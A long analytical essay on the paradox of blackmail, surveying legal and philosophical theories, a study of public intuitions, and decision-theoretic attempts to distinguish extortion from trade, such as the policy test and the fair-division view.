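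Richard Epstein, another legal scholar, worried about what blackmailers would do to protect their income. If blackmail were legal, a firm called "Blackmail, Inc." could advertise for secrets, coach its victims in deceiving their families and press them for money until some of them stole it. This explanation fits the unfaithful husband better than someone who hides bed-wetting from colleagues, since that secret defrauds nobody. The risk of theft doesn't explain the ban by itself either, because people also steal to buy jewellery, which is legal to sell.

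### Other people's leverage

James Lindgren argued in 1984 that a blackmailer uses someone else's bargaining chips. If the letters reveal an affair, the threat to expose them works because of what the writer's husband might do. The man holding them makes money from a dispute between the couple in which he has no stake. By contrast, a driver who threatens to sue for the cost of repairing a damaged car is using their own claim.

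Lindgren describes blackmail as bargaining with someone else's leverage, which fits many cases. Berman's counterexample is a group of Nazis who threaten to march through Skokie, a town with many Holocaust survivors, unless the residents pay them to stay away. This seems to be blackmail, but the only leverage they use is their own right to march. Hardin objects that the description also covers ordinary trade, because traders constantly profit from other people's leverage. A dealer who knows that one person wants to sell and another wants to buy can profit from both while keeping them ignorant of each other. Lindgren conceded that he had not shown why using someone else's leverage should be a crime.

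Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains another well-known proposal, based on the idea of an *unproductive exchange*. In such an exchange, the buyer ends up no better off than if the seller had had nothing to do with her. Also, if the seller is only promising not to do something, he planned to do it solely to sell the promise. Paying a neighbour to drop plans for an ugly building is productive if he really wanted the building, but unproductive if he drew up the plans only to be paid for dropping them. The author's £60 buys her nothing she wouldn't have had without the blackmailer, whereas the buyer of the piano is £40 better off for dealing with the seller.

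The test misses some blackmail when the blackmailer protects the victim from someone worse. In an example of Berman's, a man's former mistress is about to tell his wife about their affair when she sees an advertisement for Blackmail, Inc. She sells the firm her love letters instead, and the firm sells them to him. He is arguably better off because the firm exists, but most people would still call this blackmail. The test also covers some harmless exchanges. An office worker buys four boxes of cookies from a colleague's daughter for $16, only to avoid looking mean, and wishes that nobody had asked. That exchange is unproductive, but prosecuting the girl would be absurd.

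Berman doubts that Nozick meant unproductiveness to be a sufficient reason for punishment. Nozick introduced the idea while discussing how much the state should compensate people when it forbids them to do something risky. If paying them to stop would have been an unproductive exchange, they should get only enough to leave them no worse off, and the people they were endangering should keep all the gains. Under this rule, the holder of the letters should get nothing for his silence, because he loses nothing by staying silent. One could accept this rule for dividing gains without thinking that he should go to prison.

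The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy thought that blackmail and some hard bargains were both immoral because they take unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability. In his example, a dying boy would love a baseball signed by Babe Ruth. The owner of the last one for sale asks the boy's parent for $6,000, knowing that's all the money the parent has. Murphy thought the law should punish blackmail but not this sale, partly because legal blackmail would encourage people to invade one another's privacy and partly because courts couldn't draw a workable line between fair and unfair sales. Berman replies that the owner is presumably free to sell the ball at a fair price. If the comparison holds, the blackmailer should also be free to sell his silence at a fair price, which most people would deny.

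### The next demand

The legal scholar George Fletcher argued that the law punishes blackmail because the blackmailer can make further demands. Once the author has paid £60, the man knows that she will pay, and he still knows her secret. The demand gives him lasting power over her, whereas telling her husband would hurt her once. Fletcher thought that preventing this kind of domination was a central purpose of criminal law.

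Berman tests Fletcher's account with a judicial nominee who once smoked marijuana. Just before the confirmation vote, a blackmailer demands $10,000 to keep quiet. The nominee isn't ashamed of the marijuana and won't care who knows about it after the vote, so the blackmailer couldn't use the secret to demand more later. The demand still looks like blackmail. Parents, teachers and employers also have lasting power over people without committing a crime, so Fletcher needs to explain what makes the blackmailer's power wrongful.

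The law could deter repeated demands by enforcing the blackmailer's bargain. Hardin imagines a contract under which a blackmailer who breaks his promise must pay a penalty larger than anything he could gain by breaking it. The author being blackmailed would then be safe from him, but not from the next person to learn her secret. Hardin thinks this remaining risk may be a good reason to ban blackmail even if a single deal wrongs nobody.

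### Bad motives

Gordon concentrates on what she calls the central case, in which the blackmailer gathers information solely to get money or some other advantage from the victim and has no wish to publish it except as leverage. She argues that he wrongs the victim by deliberately using harm for his own gain. According to Berman, her argument draws on the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm people intend from harm they merely foresee. The good that publishing a secret may do the public doesn't excuse someone whose direct aim is to do harm.

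Gordon's central case does not cover a biographer who has good reasons to publish a damaging book but offers to drop it if its subject pays the costs. She accepts that the law punishes more than her central case. Berman also thinks Gordon looks at the wrong motive, because she asks why the blackmailer makes the threat and finds that he wants money, as does the man selling the piano.

In *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, Westen (2012) traces the remaining paradoxical cases to the same intuition about double effect. People tend to blame someone whose purpose is to inflict harm, even if that person reasonably believes the harm is the lesser evil. Westen thinks that lawmakers misapply this intuition when they punish blackmail in such cases, and that the paradox will last until someone persuades them that they are misapplying it.

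Berman's own solution is to ask what the blackmailer's motives or beliefs would be if he carried out the threat. Suppose again that an acquaintance knows about a husband's affair. Telling the wife would hurt the husband, so the acquaintance has a duty to consider carefully whether that would be justified. The demand is wrong whatever he concludes, because it is wrong to offer his silence for money if he thinks she ought to know, and wrong to threaten to tell her if he thinks she ought not to.

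Berman then argues that the threat is probably wrong. Working out whether the wife ought to know takes some effort, which people seldom make unless they intend to act on the answer. A man who will keep quiet for $10,000 evidently has no such intention, so he probably never concluded that he ought to tell her. Telling her anyway would be wrong, because he would be hurting the husband without believing it was justified. He is therefore threatening to do wrong, as in any other extortion. An honest informant can tell the wife without acting wrongly, because the informant believes she should know.

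The blackmailer's demand is only evidence of what he believes, and it can mislead. Berman describes a case in which a close friend of the wife sincerely believes that she should know her husband's secret, but needs money for a child's emergency operation and asks the husband for it in return for silence. He refuses, and the friend tells her with some relief. The friend does nothing wrong by telling her, so Berman's theory has trouble explaining why the threat was wrong. Berman also admits that a blackmailer might think the husband deserves to suffer and that either exposure or a large payment would be enough punishment. He doubts that this belief would often excuse a blackmailer, who stands to gain by making the punishment too severe.

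Courts may be uncomfortable with a crime that depends on motives. *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996) traces the puzzle partly to the law's rarely considering why people act. Motives are also of limited use to the woman who wrote the letters, because she can't see what the man believes and stands to lose just as much whether he is wicked or merely confused.

The legal scholar Leo Katz, whose theory is close to Berman's, answered the objection that the blackmail victim prefers to pay. In his example, a burglar threatens to beat a man unless he reveals the combination of his safe. The man would rather take the beating, so the burglar beats him. The next night another burglar makes the same threat, but finds the combination on a scrap of paper and empties the safe, although the man begs to be beaten instead. Katz thinks the first burglar committed the worse crime, even though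 the man preferred the beating. By the same reasoning, a blackmail victim's preference for paying doesn't make taking the money a minor wrong.

### The case for legal blackmail

Some libertarians think blackmail should be legal. The economist Murray Rothbard said so in 1962, and Walter Block has since defended the view in nearly twenty papers, some with co-authors. They argue that the law should punish only violence, or threats of violence, against people and their property, and that a blackmailer uses neither. In their view he sells a service, and Block says he no more takes the victim's money than a baker takes a customer's. Block also tries to show that each theory in favour of punishing blackmail fails by its own standards.

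Berman replies that most theorists of criminal law don't accept such a narrow limit on what the state may punish, and that they needn't refute libertarianism before discussing blackmail. He also rejects the comparison with the baker, because an acquaintance who exposes a gay man's sexuality wrongs him, while a baker who keeps his bread doesn't wrong the customer. This is a good answer when the disclosure would be wrong, but it doesn't cover the unfaithful husband unless one also accepts something like Berman's theory of motives.

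Joel Feinberg, a liberal, agreed with the libertarians about the husband. Feinberg thought it should be a crime to sell silence if the seller has a duty to speak, or to threaten disclosure if there is a duty to keep quiet. He thought someone who learns of an affair may have neither duty, and should then be free to charge for silence. Michael Gorr found this conclusion "astonishing". He argued that there is a right answer about whether the wife should know, even if nobody is sure what it is. The blackmailer must therefore be offering to hide what he should reveal or threatening to reveal what he should hide. Berman objects that someone who honestly can't tell what to do might reasonably flip a coin. If so, it is unclear why he may not let the husband's willingness to pay decide instead.

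Russell Christopher tried to show that punishing blackmail leads to a contradiction. He asked how the law should treat a threat to make a blackmail threat, and argued that there are good reasons for each of three conflicting answers: it is worse than blackmail, equally bad, or less bad. Making blackmail legal would remove the contradiction. Berman replies that the answer can vary from case to case. A threat to make a blackmail demand in a moment is as bad as the demand itself, while a threat to make one in ten years is less bad.

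### Unwarranted demands

English courts can avoid much of this argument because blackmail under the Theft Act 1968 depends on whether the person making the demand believed that both the demand and the menaces were justified, not on whether the threatened act is lawful.

If the author owes the man £60, he may well believe that he has reasonable grounds for demanding it and that threatening to sue is a proper way to get it. If he threatens to publish her letters instead, the demand may still be reasonable, but he would have to believe that publication was a proper way to collect a debt. If she owes him nothing, he will struggle to show that he believed he had any grounds for the demand, however mild the threat. The court has to consider what he believed, so someone with unusual but sincere moral views has a better defence than someone who knows that the demand or the threat is wrong.

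American laws vary more. In *Competing Theories of Blackmail*, Robinson, Cahill and Bartels compared the laws of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the federal government. Nineteen of the 52 follow the approach of the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws. Under the Code, people who threaten to expose a secret have a defence if they believe the secret is true and only want the other person to behave in a way reasonably related to it, for example by putting right a wrong. Like the English test, this defence depends on how well the demand fits the threat. Another 23 have narrower exceptions, mostly for people seeking compensation or money they are owed, and ten have no explicit exceptions.

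### What the public would punish

Most theorists of blackmail appeal to intuitions they expect readers to share. Robinson and colleagues tested whether people do share them by giving eleven stories to 129 people, recruited through flyers and an email list and paid $4 each. In every story, Brian makes a demand of Victor. Participants rated whether Brian deserved any criminal liability, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely). The researchers worked out what six theories predicted for each story, consulting some of the theorists.

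| Brian's demand and threat | Average rating | Theories that predicted otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1,000, or I'll report that you killed a man | 2.5 | None |
| Pay $1,000 for the damage to my car, or I'll sue | −2.5 | None |
| Come to work sober, get treatment and give to charity, or I'll report your drinking | −1.6 | Lindgren |
| Pay $10,000, or I'll reveal that your famous cupcakes come from a cheap mix | 1.3 | Feinberg |
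| Pay the $4,000 my research cost, or I'll publish a damaging biography | 0.2 | No clear result |
| Pay $500, or I'll report that you cheated in the police entrance exam | 1.6 | Fletcher |
| Withdraw your application to the police, or I'll report that you cheated | −1.1 | Feinberg, Lindgren, Isenbergh |
| Cut down your tree, or I'll post photos of you having sex | 2.3 | Fletcher, Isenbergh |
| Pay $1,000, or I'll tell our anti-smoking boss that you smoke | 0.7 | Feinberg, Fletcher, Isenbergh |
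| Pay $1, or I'll report that you killed a man | 1.5 | Katz, Fletcher |
| Pay a penalty on your mortgage, or the bank will take your house (Brian works for the bank and is in love with Victor's wife) | −0.5 | Berman, Katz |

Participants were split on the biography. Berman's theory matched nine of the other ten average verdicts, Katz's and Lindgren's each matched eight, Feinberg's and Isenbergh's seven, and Fletcher's six. The Model Penal Code matched all ten. These scores are slightly inflated because the first two stories were controls on which all the theories agreed. On the remaining eight, Berman's theory matched seven verdicts and Fletcher's only four. The researchers did not test Nozick's or Gordon's theory.

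The researchers also excluded 35 people from the main analysis for giving unexpected answers to one or both controls, which could have removed people who thought blackmail should be legal. But the 21 who wouldn't punish Brian in the first story did, as a group, favour punishing him over the cupcakes and the photographs, so they don't seem to be consistent libertarians. The remaining participants were mostly young (the average age in the full sample was 25), and a different group might disagree about what should be punished.

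The two stories about cheating involve the same secret and the same threat, but participants would punish Brian for asking for $500 and not for asking Victor to give up the job he had cheated to get. They seem to have cared whether the demand was a fitting response to the secret. In the mortgage story, participants thought Brian's motive was wrongful, but on average they wouldn't punish him, perhaps because the bank had authorised him to impose the penalty. *Testing Competing Theories* (Robinson, 2013) concludes that ordinary people see blackmail as a wrong to the person threatened, based on the blackmailer's bad faith or improper motives. The mortgage story, however, suggests that a bad motive isn't enough if the demand itself is legitimate.

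### What the payoffs leave out

Hardin asked whether the structure of the game could show what is wrong with blackmail. Suppose a newspaper will pay for a secret, and the person it concerns, the target, will pay slightly more to suppress it. Hardin ranks the four possible outcomes for the blackmailer and the target from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), listing the blackmailer's ranking first.

| | Target doesn't pay | Target pays |
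|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer sells the secret to the newspaper | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Blackmailer keeps the secret | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The blackmailer does better by selling to the newspaper whether or not the target pays, and the target does better by not paying whether or not the blackmailer sells. If both follow these incentives, each gets their third-best outcome (3, 3), although both would prefer the one that is second-best for each (2, 2). This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and ordinary exchange has the same structure. The owner of a car would most like to get the buyer's money and keep the car, and the buyer would most like to get the car and keep the money. An enforceable contract lets them trade, and it would also let the blackmailer and the target trade.

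Hardin concludes that if this kind of blackmail is immoral, the reason must lie outside its strategic structure. He thinks we should judge a law by its effects on everyone, including people who might become targets. Judged in advance, a ban could benefit everyone, even if each deal would benefit both parties at the time. The same applies to plea bargaining, in which prosecutors reduce a charge in return for a guilty plea. Many American courts accept this practice, but Hardin says the same offer might count as blackmail if the law forbade it.

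A larger table of payoffs could include some of what the legal theories add, such as the cost of looking for secrets and the chance of further demands. It still wouldn't show whose leverage the blackmailer is using or whether there are reasonable grounds for the demand. A definition based only on payoffs is therefore unlikely to match the law or the judgments of the people in the study. But the author of the letters wants to know whether to pay the man, and for that decision the cost of looking for secrets and the risk of further demands may matter more than his guilt.

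## Is it blackmail if the demand would never be made to someone known not to pay?

A commenter on Armstrong's extortion tree proposed that extortion differs from trade because its target gains from being known never to respond, whereas a trading partner gains from being known to respond. The woman who wrote the letters would be better off if everybody knew that she never paid for silence, because the man holding them would then have nothing to gain from a demand. Someone who wants a car would be worse off if everybody knew that he never paid for cars, because nobody would offer him one. A participant in the discussion of Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* made the same point by saying that you want the threatener to pick someone else but the trader to pick you.

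This policy test doesn't require a view about what people owe one another. The commenter thought norms matter only if they affect what the other party would do when expecting no response.

### Taking away the hope of payment

The policy test depends on what the man would have done if he had believed that a demand would get him nothing, while the default depends on what would have happened without a demand. The answers are often the same, as in the case of the letters, where he keeps quiet either way. They differ when somebody prepares for a demand in advance.

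Suppose your neighbour is playing loud music and asks for $10 to turn it down. If he likes it loud, he would play it even if he knew you would never pay, so you are better off being able to buy some quiet. If he plays it only so that people will pay him to stop, he wouldn't have started if he knew you would never pay. If we imagine only that he doesn't ask for money, the music still plays in both cases, so both requests look like offers. The second request is extortion because he wouldn't be playing the music if he had no hope of payment. The same reasoning applies to someone who steals a painting in order to sell it back.

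The policy test also helps with two of Armstrong's disputed defaults. He saw no difference, apart from the default, between police who guard taxpayers' shops and police who refrain from wrecking them. But if shopkeepers were known never to pay anyone, burglars would still break in, while police would have no reason to wreck the shops. Shopkeepers therefore gain from being known to pay guards but not wreckers. In the second case, photographers who work where couples meet in secret would go out of business if couples never bought the pictures. Couples as a group would gain from refusing, even if no photographer ever planned to extort money.

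The commenter's definition concerns a single target, so it has to be extended to groups to cover cases where one target's refusal gives that target little or no protection. One couple's refusal would hardly affect where photographers work. Similarly, a blackmailer might frighten his other victims by publishing the letters of a woman known never to pay. She would gain nothing from her reputation, but his victims would all gain if none of them ever paid.

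### The green car and the Baron

Yudkowsky uses a simpler version of the test, which is whether the threatener would still make the threat if the victim were a rock. He was answering a puzzle of Armstrong's in which a buyer orders a £100 car that both sides presume will be black. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150, so the buyer doesn't specify the colour in the contract. The seller then commits to painting the car green, at a large loss, unless the buyer pays another £10.

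This is blackmail by Yudkowsky's test, because the seller would have no motive to paint the car green if the buyer were known not to pay. The size of his loss doesn't matter, as long as green paint costs at least as much as black. If green paint cost 50p, he would use it anyway, and charging extra for black would be an ordinary offer. The same would be true if he already had green paint that was about to go off and would have to spend £9 on a trip to buy black.

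Courts have dealt with similar threats, which Elhauge calls "contrived" because nobody would have done the threatened act if threats had been impossible. He describes a couple who agreed to buy a house and then divorced, which meant they would have to resell it. They wanted to change the deal, so they threatened to complete the purchase and resell to a buyer the seller would dislike, which would have cost them even more than breaking the contract. The court refused to enforce the new terms they obtained. Elhauge agrees with the ruling, because the divorce gave them a reason to back out but no reason to carry out their threat.

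Another participant in the online debate described a Baron who has letters that would embarrass a Countess. A tabloid has offered him $100,000 for them. Out of friendship he gives her the chance to buy them for $50,000, though he hopes she will refuse. Most people would still call this blackmail, but the policy test counts it as an offer because the Countess gains from being known to pay. If she were known never to pay, the letters would be in the newspaper. If a Baronet also had letters of hers but would have to pay to get them published, she should want a reputation for refusing the Baronet but not the Baron.

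Elhauge reaches the same result for a reporter who would publish a story whether or not its subject could pay to suppress it. The reporter's proposal is an "uncontrived warning", and both of them would be better off with a deal than with publication. He thinks the law may still have reason to forbid the deal, because the deal deprives readers of information they would otherwise get. That reason is strongest when the story concerns a crime, and it applies even if the deal doesn't wrong the person who pays.

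Another definition, from the discussion of Nesov's question, applies to games with only one Nash equilibrium. Suppose one player makes a credible threat and the other, having made no commitments, responds as well as possible. The first player is being "too pushy" if they end up better off than in the equilibrium and the other ends up worse off. The example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player also has a nuclear bomb that would kill everyone. Both players would defect if there were no threats, but the player with the bomb can force the other to cooperate and then defect.

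By this definition, the man with the letters is too pushy. Without threats, he would keep quiet and she would keep her money, but a credible threat gets him £60 from her. The maker of the green car is too pushy as well, because without the threat he would use black paint and get no extra money. The Baron isn't, because without his proposal the Countess's letters would go to the tabloid.

Oscar Cunningham, replying to Armstrong, defined blackmail as a commitment that makes its target wish she had committed earlier to not doing what the other person wants, and had told him so. The letter writer and the car buyer both wish they had done this. The Countess does not, because the Baron would then have sold the letters to the tabloid.

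### Making oneself spiteful

If someone would do the harm anyway, his demand counts as an offer. A participant in the discussion of Nesov's question noticed that this would give his opponents an incentive to make themselves a little sadistic, so that they would do the harm anyway and their threats would look like offers. Suppose the man with the letters teaches himself to enjoy exposing people, until the pleasure is worth more to him than the £10 that publishing costs. He would now publish the letters of a woman who never pays. Accepting his demand for £60 would leave her £40 better off than publication would.

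The same participant replied that the man wouldn't have made himself sadistic if he had expected his victims not to respond, so the decision to become sadistic is part of the threat. We should ask what he would have done before that decision if he had known nobody would pay. He would have stayed as he was and kept quiet.

Elhauge treats other preparations the same way. A company might borrow heavily so that it couldn't pay full damages for breaking a contract, which would make its threat to break the contract credible. If it borrowed only to make the threat credible, the threat is still contrived. Elhauge also describes a loan shark who cultivates a violent character because debtors pay violent men. He may later kill a debtor because he has become violent, even if he does it in secret and it can't help his reputation. His character makes his threats credible, but he wouldn't have developed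 it if threats never worked.

This is a good reply when somebody chose to become spiteful, but it is harder to apply when nobody did. One participant cited poisonous frogs, which get no direct benefit from harming the animals that eat them. Frogs didn't choose to be poisonous, but they probably wouldn't be if predators took no notice of poison. A man may have a vengeful temper for much the same reason, since vengeful people have tended to get their way. If we go back far enough, his temper looks like a preparation for threats. But a woman deciding today how to answer him can't affect how tempers evolved. If no policy open to her could have made him less vengeful, he really does not respond to what she does.

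The woman who wrote the letters may also not know whether the man has always been spiteful or made himself that way, though she can see that he would enjoy publishing them. If he has always been spiteful, she is better off being known to pay him.

### What a rock would do

Armstrong objected to Yudkowsky's rock by imagining one that automatically responds to "I'll paint it green" with "please don't, I'll offer £10", which would make it profitable to threaten. To get the intended result, we have to specify a rock that doesn't pay, and Armstrong thought that deciding what counts as a rock was much like deciding what counts as the default. In the discussion of Nesov's question, someone similarly objected that an agent that can't respond to incentives isn't well defined, because it still has to do something.

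The rock test gives no single answer in a case about two siblings in a desert, because the result depends on what the rock is assumed to do. The siblings' mother will die unless one of them stays to shade her. You are planning to leave for a better life and send money home, but your brother leaves first, knowing that you will feel forced to stay. He would happily leave if you were a rock that happened to be shading her, but he would have to stay if you were a rock about to roll away.

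The policy test does better here because we can specify which response the target is known to refuse. If your brother knew that you would never stay behind on your own, he couldn't leave without letting your mother die. You would gain from having that reputation, so the test surprisingly counts his departure as extortion, even though he has made no demand. One participant preferred to call it a *fait accompli*, meaning that he acted first and left you to deal with it. An agent that wants to avoid exploitation has reason to worry about both extortion and faits accomplis.

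Even when it is clear that you won't pay, whether the demand counts as extortion depends on the other party's character. Suppose a child is drowning in a pond and a stranger offers to pull her out if you pay him $1,000. He is extorting money if he would save her anyway once he was sure you wouldn't pay, but making an offer if he would let her drown. The more callous stranger therefore counts as a trader, which is awkward for anyone who wants the word "extortion" to express blame. The distinction is still useful to someone deciding whether to pay, because refusing saves the child only if the stranger cares enough to rescue her for nothing.

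### A world where she never pays

To apply any of these tests, we have to imagine a world in which the target has a different policy, and there is no agreed method for doing this. Nesov pointed out that a more or less deterministic process led the other party to make his demand. If that process could only have produced a demand, supposing that it didn't is a contradiction. Anything follows logically from a contradiction, so we could conclude anything about what would happen in the imagined world.

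One participant answered that we should change as little as possible. We could simulate the world up to the moment before the demand, then tap the man's brain so that he decides against making it, which would leave the moon unaffected. Nesov agreed that people reason like this all the time, but asked why it works and what exactly we should change. If we replace you with a different sort of person, should we also change what other people think about you?

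To apply the policy test, we mainly have to imagine other people thinking differently. We could suppose that the man holding the letters wrongly believes their writer won't pay, or that she really never pays and he knows it. But if she had always been like that, she might have been more cautious in other ways too, and never written the letters. Armstrong liked the commenter's proposal as a definition of the default, but thought it might be hard to work out honestly what would have happened.

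The definition may also be circular. If blackmail is any demand that an agent benefits from being known to refuse, the advice to be known for refusing blackmail is true by definition. Nesov suspected that the category merely restated the decision. But the agent still has to find out what the other party would do without any hope of payment. The definition also leaves open whether to refuse a demand that comes anyway, and a causal decision theorist may argue for paying.

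People can sometimes find out what the other party would do without first settling the theory. Elhauge applies his test to a 2012 US Supreme Court case about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress had threatened to withdraw states' existing Medicaid money if they refused to expand the programme. The court ruled this threat coercive, but allowed Congress to withhold the new money intended for the expansion.

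Elhauge argues that the ruling fits what Congress would have done if it couldn't make threats. No significant group in Congress preferred having no Medicaid to keeping the existing programme, and Congress did not try to abolish Medicaid even after it became more conservative following the ruling. The threat to withdraw the existing money was therefore contrived. But Congress had offered the new money only to get the expansion, so it would not have given that money to states that refused. Public evidence could help to show what Congress would have done in this case, whereas a private blackmailer can hide his preferences.

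### Threats in self-defence

Suppose a kidnapper threatens to kill a hostage unless he gets a million dollars. The police tell him that they will kill him if he kills the hostage. He now wishes he had hired someone to kill the hostage automatically if the money didn't arrive, and had told the police. Their threat would then have been useless, so they might not have made it. By Cunningham's definition, the police are blackmailing the kidnapper.

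A similar problem arises with a woman who would scratch and scream if anyone grabbed her handbag. A thief would do better if the woman knew that nothing could deter him and that fighting back was pointless. Likewise, a parent would do better if a child knew that a tantrum would never get him a toy. The two cases have the same structure, but most people would accuse only the child of extortion. The obvious explanation is that the woman is protecting something that belongs to her, while the child wants something he has no right to. But this explanation brings back the moral standard that the policy test was supposed to avoid.

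One reply is to count a threat made in response to another threat as retaliation, provided it is proportionate. The police could then threaten to shoot the kidnapper, but not to kill his mother. This again relies on a judgment about who started it and what is proportionate. It may be better to accept that the police's threat is blackmail under the policy test. The kidnapper would have an advantage if he were known to ignore threats, which is one reason to fear kidnappers who do. The test can identify this advantage without implying that he deserves it.

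### The price of a sale

Armstrong found that Cunningham's definition covered every example he could think of, including ordinary sales. Suppose Armstrong owns an object that he values at £9 and you value at £1,000, and he commits to refusing any offer of £10 or less. You will pay, but you wish you had let him know earlier that you would never go above £9.50. He would then have set a lower price, so by Cunningham's definition he is blackmailing you.

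The policy test avoids this result if we suppose you were known never to pay anything. He would keep the MacGuffin and you would go without, so this is a trade. But if we suppose you were known never to pay more than £9.50, you would be better off, so his insistence on more than £10 looks like extortion. The answer depends on whether we judge the whole sale or just the last 50p of the price.

Assuming that without threats each person simply does what is best for them whatever the other does, the definitions give these results:

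| Demand | Result if the target is known never to pay | Is it "too pushy"? | Does the target wish she had committed herself to refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 for silence about the letters | Silence | Yes | Yes |
| £10 extra for a black car | A black car at the original price | Yes | Yes |
| $50,000 for letters that a tabloid wants | Publication | No | No |
| More than £10 for a MacGuffin that its owner values at £9 | No MacGuffin | No | Yes |
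| £60 for a piano that its owner must otherwise pay to remove | A free piano | Yes | Yes |

The piano is a problem for all three definitions, as it was for the attempts to define the default from the game itself. A seller who knew that his neighbour would never pay would give her the piano, so his request for £60 counts as extortion. If a dealer would pay £30, the seller would sell to the dealer instead, and the neighbour would lose out by refusing to pay anything. She would still gain from being known to refuse any price above £31. "Too pushy" says its author has no idea what to do about bargaining games, which have many equilibria.

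Starting the policy test at an earlier point can justify part of a price. In another version of Armstrong's example, the owner bought the MacGuffin for £500 in order to sell it to you. Armstrong thought that asking for more than £10 would then feel perfectly reasonable, although the structure of the deal is the same. The policy test gives a different result if we start before the owner bought the MacGuffin. If you were known never to pay more than £10, he wouldn't have bought it and you couldn't have had it. Elhauge makes a similar allowance for ships that search for wrecks to salvage. If the usual reward doesn't cover the cost of searching, their demand for more is uncontrived, because they wouldn't have been there if they couldn't ask for more.

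None of this shows how to divide what remains. Elhauge considers a seller whose goods are worth more to one buyer than to anyone else. The seller would accept the lowest price in the range if he couldn't insist on more, so any higher price depends on a contrived threat by him. Likewise, any price below the highest depends on a contrived threat by the buyer, who would pay the highest price if she couldn't insist on less. Every price in the range therefore depends on a contrived threat from at least one side, and Elhauge concludes that his test doesn't help in such cases.

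Armstrong tested the boundary with a very mild demand and a very harsh one. In the first, the holder of some letters asks only for an evening's conversation before giving them back. Yudkowsky replied that this is still blackmail if publishing the letters would leave the holder worse off, because the holder wouldn't bother threatening someone who ignored such threats. In the second, the owner of a trinket that can save your civilisation refuses to sell it for less than 99.9% of everything your civilisation is worth. If you were known never to buy, you would all die, so by the policy test this is a trade. Yudkowsky called it a problem of dividing the gains, and left open whether that would be a different problem from blackmail in a finished theory.

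## Is blackmail simply being bargained against unfairly?

Yudkowsky saw the price of the trinket as a problem of dividing gains. Oscar Cunningham's definition of blackmail had turned out to cover ordinary sales, and in a further reply to Armstrong he argued that blackmail is a problem of dividing gains too. On this view, a blackmailer bargains unfairly, and the rule against giving in to blackmail is part of a more general rule against accepting an unfair share.

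### Money on the table

Cunningham starts with the MacGuffin, which its owner values at £9 and the buyer at £1,000. If the owner hands it over, and the buyer gives him £9 and puts another £991 on the table, both are as well off as they were at the start. The £991 is the gains from trade, and they only have to decide how to split it.

He then retells the story of the letters in the same way. Suppose the man burns the letters. This saves him the £10 it would have cost to release them, so he puts £10 on the table. Burning them also saves their author £100 of harm, so she puts down £100. Both are now as well off as if he had released the letters, and there is £110 on the table.

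| | Holder's gain | Author's gain |
|---|---|---|
| He releases the letters | 0 | 0 |
| He keeps quiet for nothing | 10 | 100 |
| She pays £45 | 55 | 55 |
| She pays £60 | 70 | 40 |

If the blackmailer asks for nothing, he and the author each take back their own money. Cunningham thinks this division, (10, 100), is the natural focal point, and that asking for more is rude because it is greedy. He advises demanding a fair share in any problem of dividing gains, where "fair" refers loosely to the focal point. If the author's fair share is £100, she should accept nothing less, which means paying the blackmailer nothing. On this view, refusing blackmail is the same as refusing an unfair split.

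As a player of the Ultimatum Game, the blackmailer seemed only slightly stingy when he left the author the equivalent of $3.60 out of $10, but if her fair share is £100, he should have left her about $9.10.

In 2010, a participant in the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* made a similar suggestion, that people cry blackmail when there is already a focal point and someone threatens to leave them worse off than it. Their outrage commits them to punishing that person. In everyday life the focal point is usually that people leave one another alone, since most people have no dealings with most others. But if a child is drowning, the focal point is that a passer-by saves her, so a stranger who wants $1,000 for doing it seems like a blackmailer.

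The same participant noticed that both sides in a dispute sometimes feel blackmailed. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering people. The reduction can explain this if the two sides disagree about what wage is fair, because each then sees the other as forcing it below the fair point.

### How a rejection feels

Another participant in the discussion with Armstrong, writing as wedrifid, suggested that calling something blackmail is how the decision to reject an offer in the Ultimatum Game feels from the inside. People perceive blackmail and hard bargaining as different kinds of situation, even when the payoffs are the same, and this perception helps them decide what to reject. Where they draw the line is somewhat arbitrary, which is why focal points and established norms are so useful.

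Nesov called this a satisfactory reduction of the original puzzle. Nesov had suggested that "blackmail" is how it feels when one's mind advises against cooperating. The suggestion was deliberately vague, because Nesov wanted to avoid defining blackmail by the default or by focal points, which seemed as confusing as blackmail itself. In the Ultimatum Game, "not cooperating" has the more exact meaning of rejecting a proposed split. The game also explains why people keep mentioning the default, which they use to judge whether a split is fair.

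The psychological version oversimplifies how people use the word. Wedrifid called it only about two-thirds serious and admitted that some people pay while calling the demand blackmail. The author might hand over her £60 and curse the man as a blackmailer, which she couldn't do if calling it blackmail just meant deciding not to pay. People also reject offers without calling them blackmail. Most Responders turn down $2 out of $10, but they would probably just call the Proposer mean.

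In a separate comment, wedrifid suggested that most people mainly respond to whether they think the threatened act is bad. Publishing someone's secrets seems aggressive, so offering not to do it for money seems like blackmail. Refusing to sell one's own property doesn't seem aggressive, and in wedrifid's culture nobody has to sell at the lowest price that would still leave them better off. If this is right, whether people call something blackmail depends on the act threatened as well as the size of the demand, and the reduction accounts only for the demand.

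### Why should silence be free?

The obvious way to share £110 fairly is to split it equally. The author would then pay £45, and she and the man would each gain £55 compared with the letters being released. The best-known solution in bargaining theory gives the same figure. By this standard, the man's demand for £60 is only £15 too high, and if he had asked for £45, she should have paid it. Most people would call that giving in to blackmail. So the reduction doesn't support refusing to pay unless (10, 100) is the fair division.

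The payoffs don't show that blackmail is simply unfair bargaining. The same table fits the piano sale, with taking the piano to the tip in place of releasing the information, and a free piano in place of free silence. Yet few people think that a man who is moving house owes his neighbour a free piano. If the fair price is £45, his demand for £60 is £15 too high, while the blackmailer's demand for £60 is £60 too high. Treating blackmail as unfair bargaining distinguishes the two cases only if someone has already decided that silence should be free and the piano shouldn't.

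We can't show from the payoffs alone that free silence is an equal split, because there is no standard way to split utility evenly between two agents, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. The unit on a utility scale is as arbitrary as the zero, so we can multiply all of the author's figures by any positive number without changing her choices. If each pound she gains counts as a tenth of a unit and each pound he gains counts as one, free silence gives each of them ten units. If each of her pounds counts as two units and his still count as one, they gain equally when she pays about £63, and a demand for £60 is slightly generous to her. To choose among these scales, we need a reason from outside the payoffs for comparing their gains at one rate instead of another.

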